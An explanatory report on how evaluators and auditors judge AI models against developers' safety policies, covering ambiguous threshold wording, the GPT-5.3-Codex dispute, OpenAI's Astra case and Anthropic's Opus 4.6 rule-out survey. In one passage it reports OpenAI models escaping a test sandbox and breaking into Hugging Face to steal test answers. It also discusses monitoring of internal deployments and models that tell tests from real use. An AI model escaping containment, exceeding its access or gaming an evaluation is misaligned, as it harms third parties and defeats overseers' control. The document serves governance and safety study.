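# How AI safety evaluators and auditors use their judgement, and when decisions depart from developers' written policies

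## Who judges whether an AI model meets its developer's safety policy

In a frontier AI safety policy, a developer of highly capable AI models states which severe risks it tests for, which results require it to add protections or stop work, and who in the company decides. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published policy. The first companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but California law now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

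People have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that the safety policy describes mostly in words, and whether the protections around the model are good enough. Most of these people work for the developer. Some work for outside organisations that the developer has given access, and a few work for governments.

### What a safety policy contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with risk domains, the areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three domains it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

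Each domain has thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer has committed to a specific response. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

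If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have tighter security and protections against misuse in place before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, safeguards are also required during development, and OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Under the policy, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

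Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting this document by August 2026, so its thresholds may change. Its general structure is common, though some policies lack parts of it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and some accountability provision in all of them. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores. Most of the others describe the dangerous capability in words and leave evaluators to match test results to the description.

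### One model from test to release

Suppose an invented company, Tarn, has trained a model called Tarn-2. Tarn's policy requires stronger safeguards before release if a model gives "substantial help" to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. Tarn uses a set of questions about rescuing failed laboratory experiments as a warning sign, and treats a score of 70% as a reason to investigate further. People at Tarn must answer at least seven questions themselves between the first test and the release.

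1. Does the policy cover this model? Tarn-2 is Tarn-1 with more training, and Tarn-1 passed four months ago. Someone must say whether the changes add up to a new model that needs the full set of tests.

2. How hard should the evaluators push? Tarn-2 scores 64% when it answers once without tools, and 73% when it may search the web and try several times. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation, and it has no natural stopping point. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Low scores have another weakness too: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

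3. What does the score show? Answering 73% of troubleshooting questions is some way from making a weapon. Tarn asks three biologists. Two think the answers would carry a novice past the steps where novices usually fail; one thinks the real obstacle is skill with the hands, which no text supplies. OpenAI describes a similar sequence. Preset scores give a first indication, then come expert attempts to misuse the model, consultations and outside tests, and the finding on the threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

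4. Who gets the benefit of the doubt? Tarn can issue a rule-out, a finding that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and then the stronger safeguards do not apply. Or it can treat the threshold as crossed because nobody can show otherwise. OpenAI reports having done this with some of its models, and Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices. Two honest evaluators could read the same three opinions and part ways here.

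5. Are the safeguards good enough? Tarn adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and testers get round it after thirty hours of work. Whether thirty hours is a lot depends on who might attack and what they stand to gain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the acceptability of the remaining risk depends on the deployment context and the broader risk landscape. No test score contains either of those.

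6. Does the company take the advice? Tarn's advisory group recommends waiting two weeks for a better filter, and a competitor is about to launch. Under an arrangement like OpenAI's, the chief executive can decline the recommendation, and the board committee must then decide whether to object.

7. What goes into the published report? Tarn can print 64%, 73% or both, and can mention the biologists' disagreement or leave it out.

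A developer may repeat much of this process for a single model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

A real case similar to Tarn-2 arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra, then an unreleased model, had done well enough in early evaluations that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not classified the model as Critical, but it paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. OpenAI had therefore restricted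 its own work for about three weeks while it was still unsure, whereas a less cautious evaluator might have waited for proof.

### The people who judge

Internal evaluators are employees of the developer who test models or advise on whether a model has reached a threshold. They see more of the evidence than anyone else, but their employer's launch depends on the answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest. The advisory group and the executives above them have the same conflict, and it may be stronger for the executives, who also answer for revenue and market position.

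Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's evidence. Some are private, such as METR and Apollo Research. Governments run others, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both government bodies have found safety problems before a model's release, which the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Developers who granted more usually did so under confidential contracts, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

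An auditor checks a developer's conduct against a written standard, which may be the developer's own policy. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider who could do this work. They rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance experience but low on knowledge of frontier AI, and give specialist AI evaluation firms the opposite ratings, so they suggest a joint team as one option. For now, the role is mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist as of December 2025. The closest they found was work such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, which they place at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

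Embedded evaluators are third-party evaluators who work inside the developer, with access to some internal systems and staff, on terms both sides agree to.

### Testing, reviewing and checking compliance

People often use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely for three different jobs, so a company's statement that outside experts "assessed" its model could refer to any of them.

| Job | Question | In Tarn's case | What a good result leaves open |
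|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | What can the model do, and do the safeguards hold? | An outside biologist tries to get weapons help from Tarn-2 | Whether Tarn followed its policy |
| Reviewing the developer's argument | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | A reviewer asks whether troubleshooting questions measure progress towards a weapon | Whether Tarn ran and scored the tests correctly |
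| Checking compliance | Did the company do what its policy requires? | A reviewer compares test dates and approvals with the policy | Whether the policy is strict enough |

A tester works on the model directly, either repeating the developer's tests or running new ones. Repeating them can expose scoring errors, or results that change when someone rewords the prompt. A reviewer of the safety argument may never use the model, and instead reads the reasoning from test results to the claim that release is safe. This reasoning is sometimes presented as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is based on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety cases come from safety-critical engineering, where a failure can kill people or destroy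 property. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies them to two AI hazards, weapons capabilities and models that deceive their developers.

Homewood and colleagues define a compliance review as one that establishes whether a company adheres to its own safety policy. An adequacy review asks whether the policy, and the way the company carries it out, are adequate to the risks. A developer that fully follows a weak policy can pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review, so how much reassurance a compliance review provides depends on the policy. In principle, a developer could also skip half the required steps and still produce a harmless model, which makes a clean test result poor evidence of compliance.

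### Discretion and divergence

Discretion is the room that a policy, a contract or a test leaves an evaluator to choose between defensible verdicts. Tarn's staff used it at nearly every step above. Divergence is a gap between what the written policy required and what the company decided or did. The border between them is hard to draw, because a company accused of departing from its policy can often reply that the policy left the matter open. Accusations of divergence cover four different situations:

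- Breach of a plain rule: Tarn's policy forbids the release of any model scoring above 70% without a misuse filter, and Tarn releases Tarn-2 at 73% with none.
- A favourable reading of an unclear rule: Tarn finds that cutting a novice's work by a third is not "substantial help".
- A required step done late or left out: the policy calls for fresh tests every six months, and Tarn runs them after nine.
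- A change to the rule: a week before the release Tarn raises its warning score from 70% to 80%, and Tarn-2 no longer sets it off.

These cases call for different evidence. Outsiders can check whether Tarn had a filter in place or ran its tests on time if they can see the records. Records can't settle what "substantial" means, so the question is whether a reasonable evaluator could have read the word as Tarn did. If so, Tarn used discretion and did not diverge from its policy. If Tarn changed a rule in the week before release, its conduct matches its policy on the day of release, and the gap appears only when someone compares that policy with the previous week's version. Lateness can be trivial or serious depending on what the late step was for. For example, tests that finish after a release cannot inform the decision to release.

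Discretion can be justified, partly because the tests are immature. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability evaluations lack technical standards, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, gives this as a reason for describing thresholds in words, which "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of risk is still developing. Rigid rules can also be too strict or too lenient. If Tarn's questions had leaked into the training data, a score of 75% might reflect memorised answers, and a mechanical rule would require costly safeguards unnecessarily. If Tarn-2 scored 60% but a biologist noticed that it could plan a kind of experiment the questions didn't cover, the same rule would not require them. Judgement also allowed OpenAI to act on Astra before it had a firm finding.

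The case against discretion is mostly about who holds it. A vague commitment lets a cautious evaluator add protection that no rule required and a hurried executive leave it out, and both can cite the same sentence. Homewood and colleagues warn that some commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of company behaviour, so a compliance review risks becoming a box-ticking exercise. More precise wording would help, but it would also give the wrong result more often. Whether greater precision is worthwhile depends on how much one trusts the tests and the people interpreting them.

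Developers hold most of the evidence about their compliance, including test logs and minutes of the meetings where executives made decisions. Outsiders see only what a company publishes or someone leaks, and even directors and many employees see only part of the rest. A lack of known breaches is therefore weak evidence that a company has followed its policy.

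## Policy wording that can be read more than one way

Two careful readers of a developer's safety policy may disagree about what it requires. Four kinds of wording can cause this: terms of degree such as "significantly", terms that the policy does not define, conditions joined by "and" or "or", and clauses that leave the judgement to experts.

The table below gives examples from three developers. The Anthropic phrases appear in METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and come from a version of the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Google DeepMind phrase comes from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies.

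| Kind of wording | Phrase | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of degree | Anthropic: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to acquire and use weapons such as biological ones | Getting a novice past one hard step counts, so stronger safeguards are due | Only help that makes success likely counts, so existing safeguards are enough |
| Term of degree | Google DeepMind: an update needs evaluation if it brings "a material increase in performance" | A large gain on any general benchmark requires new risk tests | Only a gain in a dangerous domain does, and otherwise the old tests stand |
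| Undefined term | OpenAI: "reasonably hardened targets" | An ordinary company network with up-to-date software qualifies, so a model that can attack it alone is High | The network must also have staff who detect and resist attacks, so the same model may fall short |
| Undefined term | OpenAI: "large-scale internal deployment" | Daily use by one big team requires safeguards | Only company-wide use does |
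| "And" | Anthropic: "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons | Help with making the weapon is enough if the novice can manage the rest | The model must help with both making and using it |
| Expert judgement | OpenAI: if scores stay below preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that the model is not High | The group should look at other evidence before it issues a rule-out | Low scores justify a rule-out by themselves |

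Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons thresholds specify who is being helped but not how much help is too much. Anthropic gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI defined its novice in much the same way. Google DeepMind's threshold for these weapons refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale", which could be estimated, though the estimate would depend on guesses about how many people would try to build a weapon and how many would succeed.

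Clauses that rely on expert judgement are harder for an outsider to contest than a term like "hardened", where the outsider can bring evidence about how companies defend their networks. If the policy only names the group that decides, the outsider can check whether the group met and reached a decision, but has no standard for showing that the decision was wrong.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes this as OpenAI's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

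OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do either, but it could not rule it out because the model had passed the preset levels on all three of the company's cyber benchmarks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that the model "hits 'high'". The safeguards applied either way, because OpenAI wrote in the system card that treating the model as High activated them.

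For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI adds safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" to the usual security and misuse protections. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. Internal use matters because a coding model may work on the developer's own systems, including the ones meant to contain it.

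The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its own policy required, and so broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published policies. OpenAI rejected the allegation, saying it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

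In a note in the system card, OpenAI had already written that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for every internal deployment of a High cyber model. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view, though her article is the Midas Project's own account of the dispute.

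### Testing both readings against the text

The words "in conjunction with" appear in a Preparedness Framework table that has separate columns for the threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI writes that models able to bypass its sandboxes (closed test environments) or its monitoring could, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, compromise its ability to manage every other risk. The requirement for misalignment safeguards is in the safeguards column, which does not mention autonomy.

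The table's layout supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, requiring misuse protections for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. It could have added a condition about autonomy in a few words. At least one outside reader had interpreted the rule the same way as the Midas Project before anyone had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards as triggered by High cyber capability, though it qualified this with "probably".

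Other parts of the document support OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI repeatedly describes safeguards as measures to minimise the "associated risk". In the High cyber row, the only risk that comes from the model's own conduct involves autonomy. If the model lacks autonomy, the safeguards may serve no purpose.

A second table, which covers capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track with thresholds, also supports the company's reading. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked domain. Read alone, that entry would require a report even for a model that is High only in biology, but the main table lists no misalignment safeguards for biology. The two tables are consistent if the entry applies only to models that already have long-range autonomy, which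 is how OpenAI says it meant the rule.

Calvin's claim that the text is unambiguous seems too strong. The Midas Project's reading of the disputed row is more natural, since OpenAI's requires the reader to carry a condition from one column into the next. But OpenAI could have read the row that way from the start, rather than inventing its reading afterwards.

The two readings also differ less in practice than the argument suggested. In an appendix, OpenAI lists claims a developer can establish to show that it has dealt with misalignment risk. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously". So even if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy.

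The two readings differ on the burden of proof. The Midas Project reads the policy as requiring OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy, or to establish one of the other claims, in a Safeguards Report, the internal document that sets out OpenAI's protections and the evidence that they work. OpenAI reads it as requiring that report only after the company finds that the model has long-range autonomy.

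### How OpenAI judged autonomy

The Preparedness Framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This includes deceiving people when the attack requires it. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this ability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

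The published evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy is mixed. OpenAI said in the system card that it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations end to end, a capability close to OpenAI's own definition of long-range autonomy. It also said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

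There was also evidence on the other side. Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of challenges that involve planning and running an attack in several stages, and the model solved none of them. When the model stopped early in Irregular's other tests, it had often asked for a hint or given up. OpenAI's simulated networks also had no defenders to interrupt an attack, so success there is only weak evidence that the model could carry out a long operation in a defended network.

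A reasonable evaluator could have concluded from this that the model probably lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI's use of different standards within one document is harder to defend. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that its autonomy tests were not robust. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber capability, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards on either reading of the policy.

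OpenAI had not claimed to have the safeguards fully in place. It had monitored its internally deployed models for about five months and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

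### What happened to the wording

OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have done so before the release. OpenAI had some time to do this. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company was already planning in December as though each new model could reach High. If it had amended the framework then, critics could have objected before any release depended on the change. Instead, it published the clarification in the safety report for the first model that benefited from it.

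The Preparedness Framework seems to have gone unchanged for months afterwards. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. When it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it still linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement.

OpenAI has named a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as the one that counts under California law. That document's sections on risk levels and mitigations contain no equivalent of the disputed rule. In them, OpenAI commits to tailoring its measures to the model and its deployment "as appropriate". A future dispute under that wording would be about what was appropriate, and a critic would have to rely on wording less specific than a row in a table.

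OpenAI has changed its practice more than the wording of its policy. By November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, with no exception for models that lack long-range autonomy.

No authority is known to have decided who was right. California's Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. She covered the dispute again in July and reported no ruling. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model's release.

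Nolan returned to it because of a security breach. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*… (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models had operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that such models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

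The breach involved later models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability in February. But it weakens the defence OpenAI used then, because a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy needs misalignment safeguards on both readings. OpenAI could still reply that the rule covers "large-scale internal deployment", whereas these models were taking a test. It is unclear from the framework whether an evaluation counts as deployment.

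After the breach, Johnston raised another wording problem, in the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it can build working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

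Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at Critical. He conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more severe kind of flaw than the breach demonstrated, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. His concession matters less than it may seem, because the "or" in the wording lets a model qualify through a novel attack strategy, whatever the severity of the flaws it uses. Someone would then have to decide whether the strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. A finding of Critical would have triggered the framework's halt on development. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold, and said it was conducting a review.

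### Numbers or words

A numerical threshold would have narrowed these arguments. If OpenAI had required misalignment safeguards for any model that could work unsupervised for eight hours on a named test, it and The Midas Project could still have disagreed about how to run the test, but not about which column of a table contained the condition. A number also makes it harder for a developer to adjust its standard to fit a known result.

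Finding a number that measures the right thing is difficult. OpenAI had no good test of long-range autonomy, so a numerical rule in February would have used a proxy such as TerminalBench. A model could score well on that test and still fail at a week-long attack on a defended company, or score badly because of a command-line weakness that has little to do with autonomy.

OpenAI acknowledges that the cyber benchmarks have the same problem. Its capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text, test isolated skills along attack paths set in advance. CVE-Bench covers only flaws in web applications. For these reasons, OpenAI considers strong results on all three benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for High.

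The choice of test can also determine how a model is classified. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's three benchmarks but solved nothing in Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. A policy based only on OpenAI's results would have rated the model High, but one based only on Irregular's probably would not have.

Cut-offs produce odd results for models close to them. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency required for High. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and its successor scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges, so the gap is about one challenge. If that result separated the models, a very small difference in performance led to a large difference in safeguards.

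OpenAI's threshold for AI systems that improve themselves shows another drawback of numerical criteria. A model is Critical in this domain if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the first criterion a leading indicator and the second a lagging indicator. The second is easier to verify, but by the time OpenAI could do so, AI research would already have been moving at the dangerous speed for months.

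Numerical limits also leave room for interpretation. xAI set a limit on how often a model may lie in a particular test, but according to Gallagher, it then argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. A developer may also call a threshold measurable when the text only describes it in words. OpenAI calls the cyber levels in its Frontier Governance Framework "measurable thresholds", but the middle level depends on "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

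Most of OpenAI's capability thresholds use preset scores as a first indication and a written description to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. This guards better against misleadingly high scores than misleadingly low ones, because the Safety Advisory Group may treat scores below the preset level as grounds for ruling out that the model has reached the threshold.

The case for numbers is much stronger when the rule concerns what people do. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because the time limit applies directly to what staff do, an auditor with access to the logs could check whether they complied without judging any model's capabilities.

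## Turning test results into a pass

A rule-out depends on five choices. An evaluator picks a test, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's full ability, scores the attempts, sets a cut-off, and infers from the score what the model could do outside the test. Any of these choices can change the verdict, even if everyone agrees on what the model did.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, involved all five. The company had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", a threshold it called AI R&D-4. Anthropic worries that automated research could speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the model doing the research had dangerous goals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 concluded that the model had not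 reached the threshold, but called this conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### Five choices in one assessment

Most of Anthropic's tests for this threshold can help rule out that a model has reached it, but can't show that it has. They are research tasks that an entry-level researcher should be able to do, so a model that can't do them can't replace such a researcher. A model that succeeds may still lack other abilities the job requires, such as managing a vague project for a week.

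The choice of test mattered because Opus 4.6 did much better on some tasks than others. Anthropic uses 45 hard software problems from a public benchmark to test for a lower checkpoint, the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, just under the cut-off of 22.5, so an evaluator with only this test would have placed it below that checkpoint. But when the task was to speed up the low-level code that runs AI computations, the model's best result was beyond what Anthropic would expect from an expert in 40 hours.

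The second result depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold improvement with about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours, so the model did the equivalent of slightly less than eight hours of work with the standard scaffold and more than 40 with the experimental one.

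A still better scaffold might have raised the figure again. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) makes a similar point about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts. But METR did not consider this strong evidence of danger, partly because such scaffolds would be impractical. How hard an evaluator should try to raise a model's score therefore depends on how much a real user would spend.

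Scoring also involves choices. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result. This is cautious for a rule-out, because a single success counts against it, but the best result depends partly on luck. The older Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold on the code task with the standard scaffold, so by this measure it passed the eight-hour mark while its successor did not.

For a second set of research tasks, Anthropic averaged the scores, giving more weight to the tasks it considered better made or more relevant. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 against a cut-off of 0.6. With slightly different weights, the model could have scored below the cut-off.

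Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the testing software and analyse results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to distort its own assessment, though it found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals.

Anthropic's formal cut-off for the code task was a 100-fold improvement, which the model exceeded with either scaffold. With a cut-off of 200, the result would have depended on the scaffold. But exceeding a cut-off did not trigger the safeguards for AI R&D-4. For the second set of tasks, Anthropic had said that a score above 0.6 would call for closer scrutiny. Scores below the cut-offs could therefore lead Anthropic to rule out AI R&D-4, but scores above them could not prevent it from doing so.

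Opus 4.6 passed the cut-offs on most of the research tasks. Anthropic called these tests saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to help with a rule-out, and decided to stop using them for this purpose. It also had evidence from everyday use, where the model failed a significant number of research tasks that an entry-level researcher would find straightforward. But Anthropic based the rule-out mainly on a survey of its own staff.

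### What the survey of 16 staff can show

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

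There was good reason to check, because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

However, a follow-up limited to people who said yes can only lower the count. If one respondent in five had misread the question, regardless of their answer, checking the five yes answers would remove about one mistaken yes but leave about two mistaken noes among the eleven unchecked answers.

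Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many yes answers would prevent a pass. It said only that if a model had reached the threshold, it would expect many, across most or all of its research areas. It might therefore still have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold if it had reported five yes answers out of 16.

The choice of respondents also affected the result. Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of its models, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure teams. The company saw problems with both approaches, since heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

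The table gives three ways to count the answers. The last column shows the largest share of all technical staff who might say yes, at 95% confidence, if the 16 had been a random sample.

| How the answers are counted | Yes answers | Share of respondents | Upper bound for all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | 31% | 55% |
| As Anthropic reported them | 0 of 16 | 0% | 17% |
| One person who never directly answered counted as a yes | 1 of 16 | 6% | 26% |

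If a share *p* of staff would say yes, the chance that 16 randomly chosen people all say no is (1 − *p*)^16, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. So even a unanimous no from a random sample would be compatible with roughly one in six staff saying yes. The real uncertainty is larger, since Anthropic did not choose the 16 at random.

These percentages measure how many people hold an opinion, not the probability that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. The survey also recorded that opinion crudely. Its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have reported none out of 16 whether all 16 people put the chance at 45% or at 1%. A much larger survey would not fix this, because colleagues who use the same tools can share the same mistaken view of what a better scaffold would achieve.

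This verdict had less practical effect than its importance in the policy suggests. The policy required two safeguards for a model at AI R&D-4. Anthropic already applied the first, a level of security, to Opus 4.6. The second was a written case identifying the risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had promised to prepare such a case for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on subjective capability judgements like this one. It published the case for Opus 4.6 a few days after release.

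### METR's review

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that February under a new version of its policy. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and said the model was "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. This sounds much more confident than the system card, which placed the model in a "gray zone". Part of the reason is that the system card considered whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, while the report considered whether it could automate an entire field, which is harder.

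METR reviewed this part of the report, and published its findings on 8 May, about three months after the model's release. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it grades the main claims for analytical rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim, and for adequacy of information, meaning whether the company explains its evidence clearly. It also states whether it agrees with each claim. The grades are:

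- Sufficient: METR found no issues, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the key conclusion.
- Significant issues: at least one problem creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion.
- Critical issues: at least one problem is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

Three of the five claims had significant problems with rigour. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, and that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. But it was unsure about the claim connecting them, that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to consider the risk low. METR argued that AI progress could still speed up enormously if a model did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. It also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for treating AI research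 as an early warning for other dangerous fields, though it thought Anthropic was probably right about this.

METR's most serious objections to the survey were that the lowest answer could mean any chance from 0% to 50%, and that respondents might not be able to judge accurately. Its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity had made it doubt people's estimates of AI's effects. It was especially sceptical that respondents could estimate what a model could do with the best possible elicitation when they had spent little time with the model.

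METR classed the small sample, the follow-up and the framing as minor issues. The survey began with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate the model's ability. It also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think this had happened to a serious degree, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

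It suggested adding a lower option such as "<1% chance" or a space for any percentage, using neutral wording, and surveying more people. These changes would be easy and would make a future survey more informative, but they wouldn't stop people from misjudging a model they are still learning to use.

METR found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. Anthropic privately gave METR more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was still not enough. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

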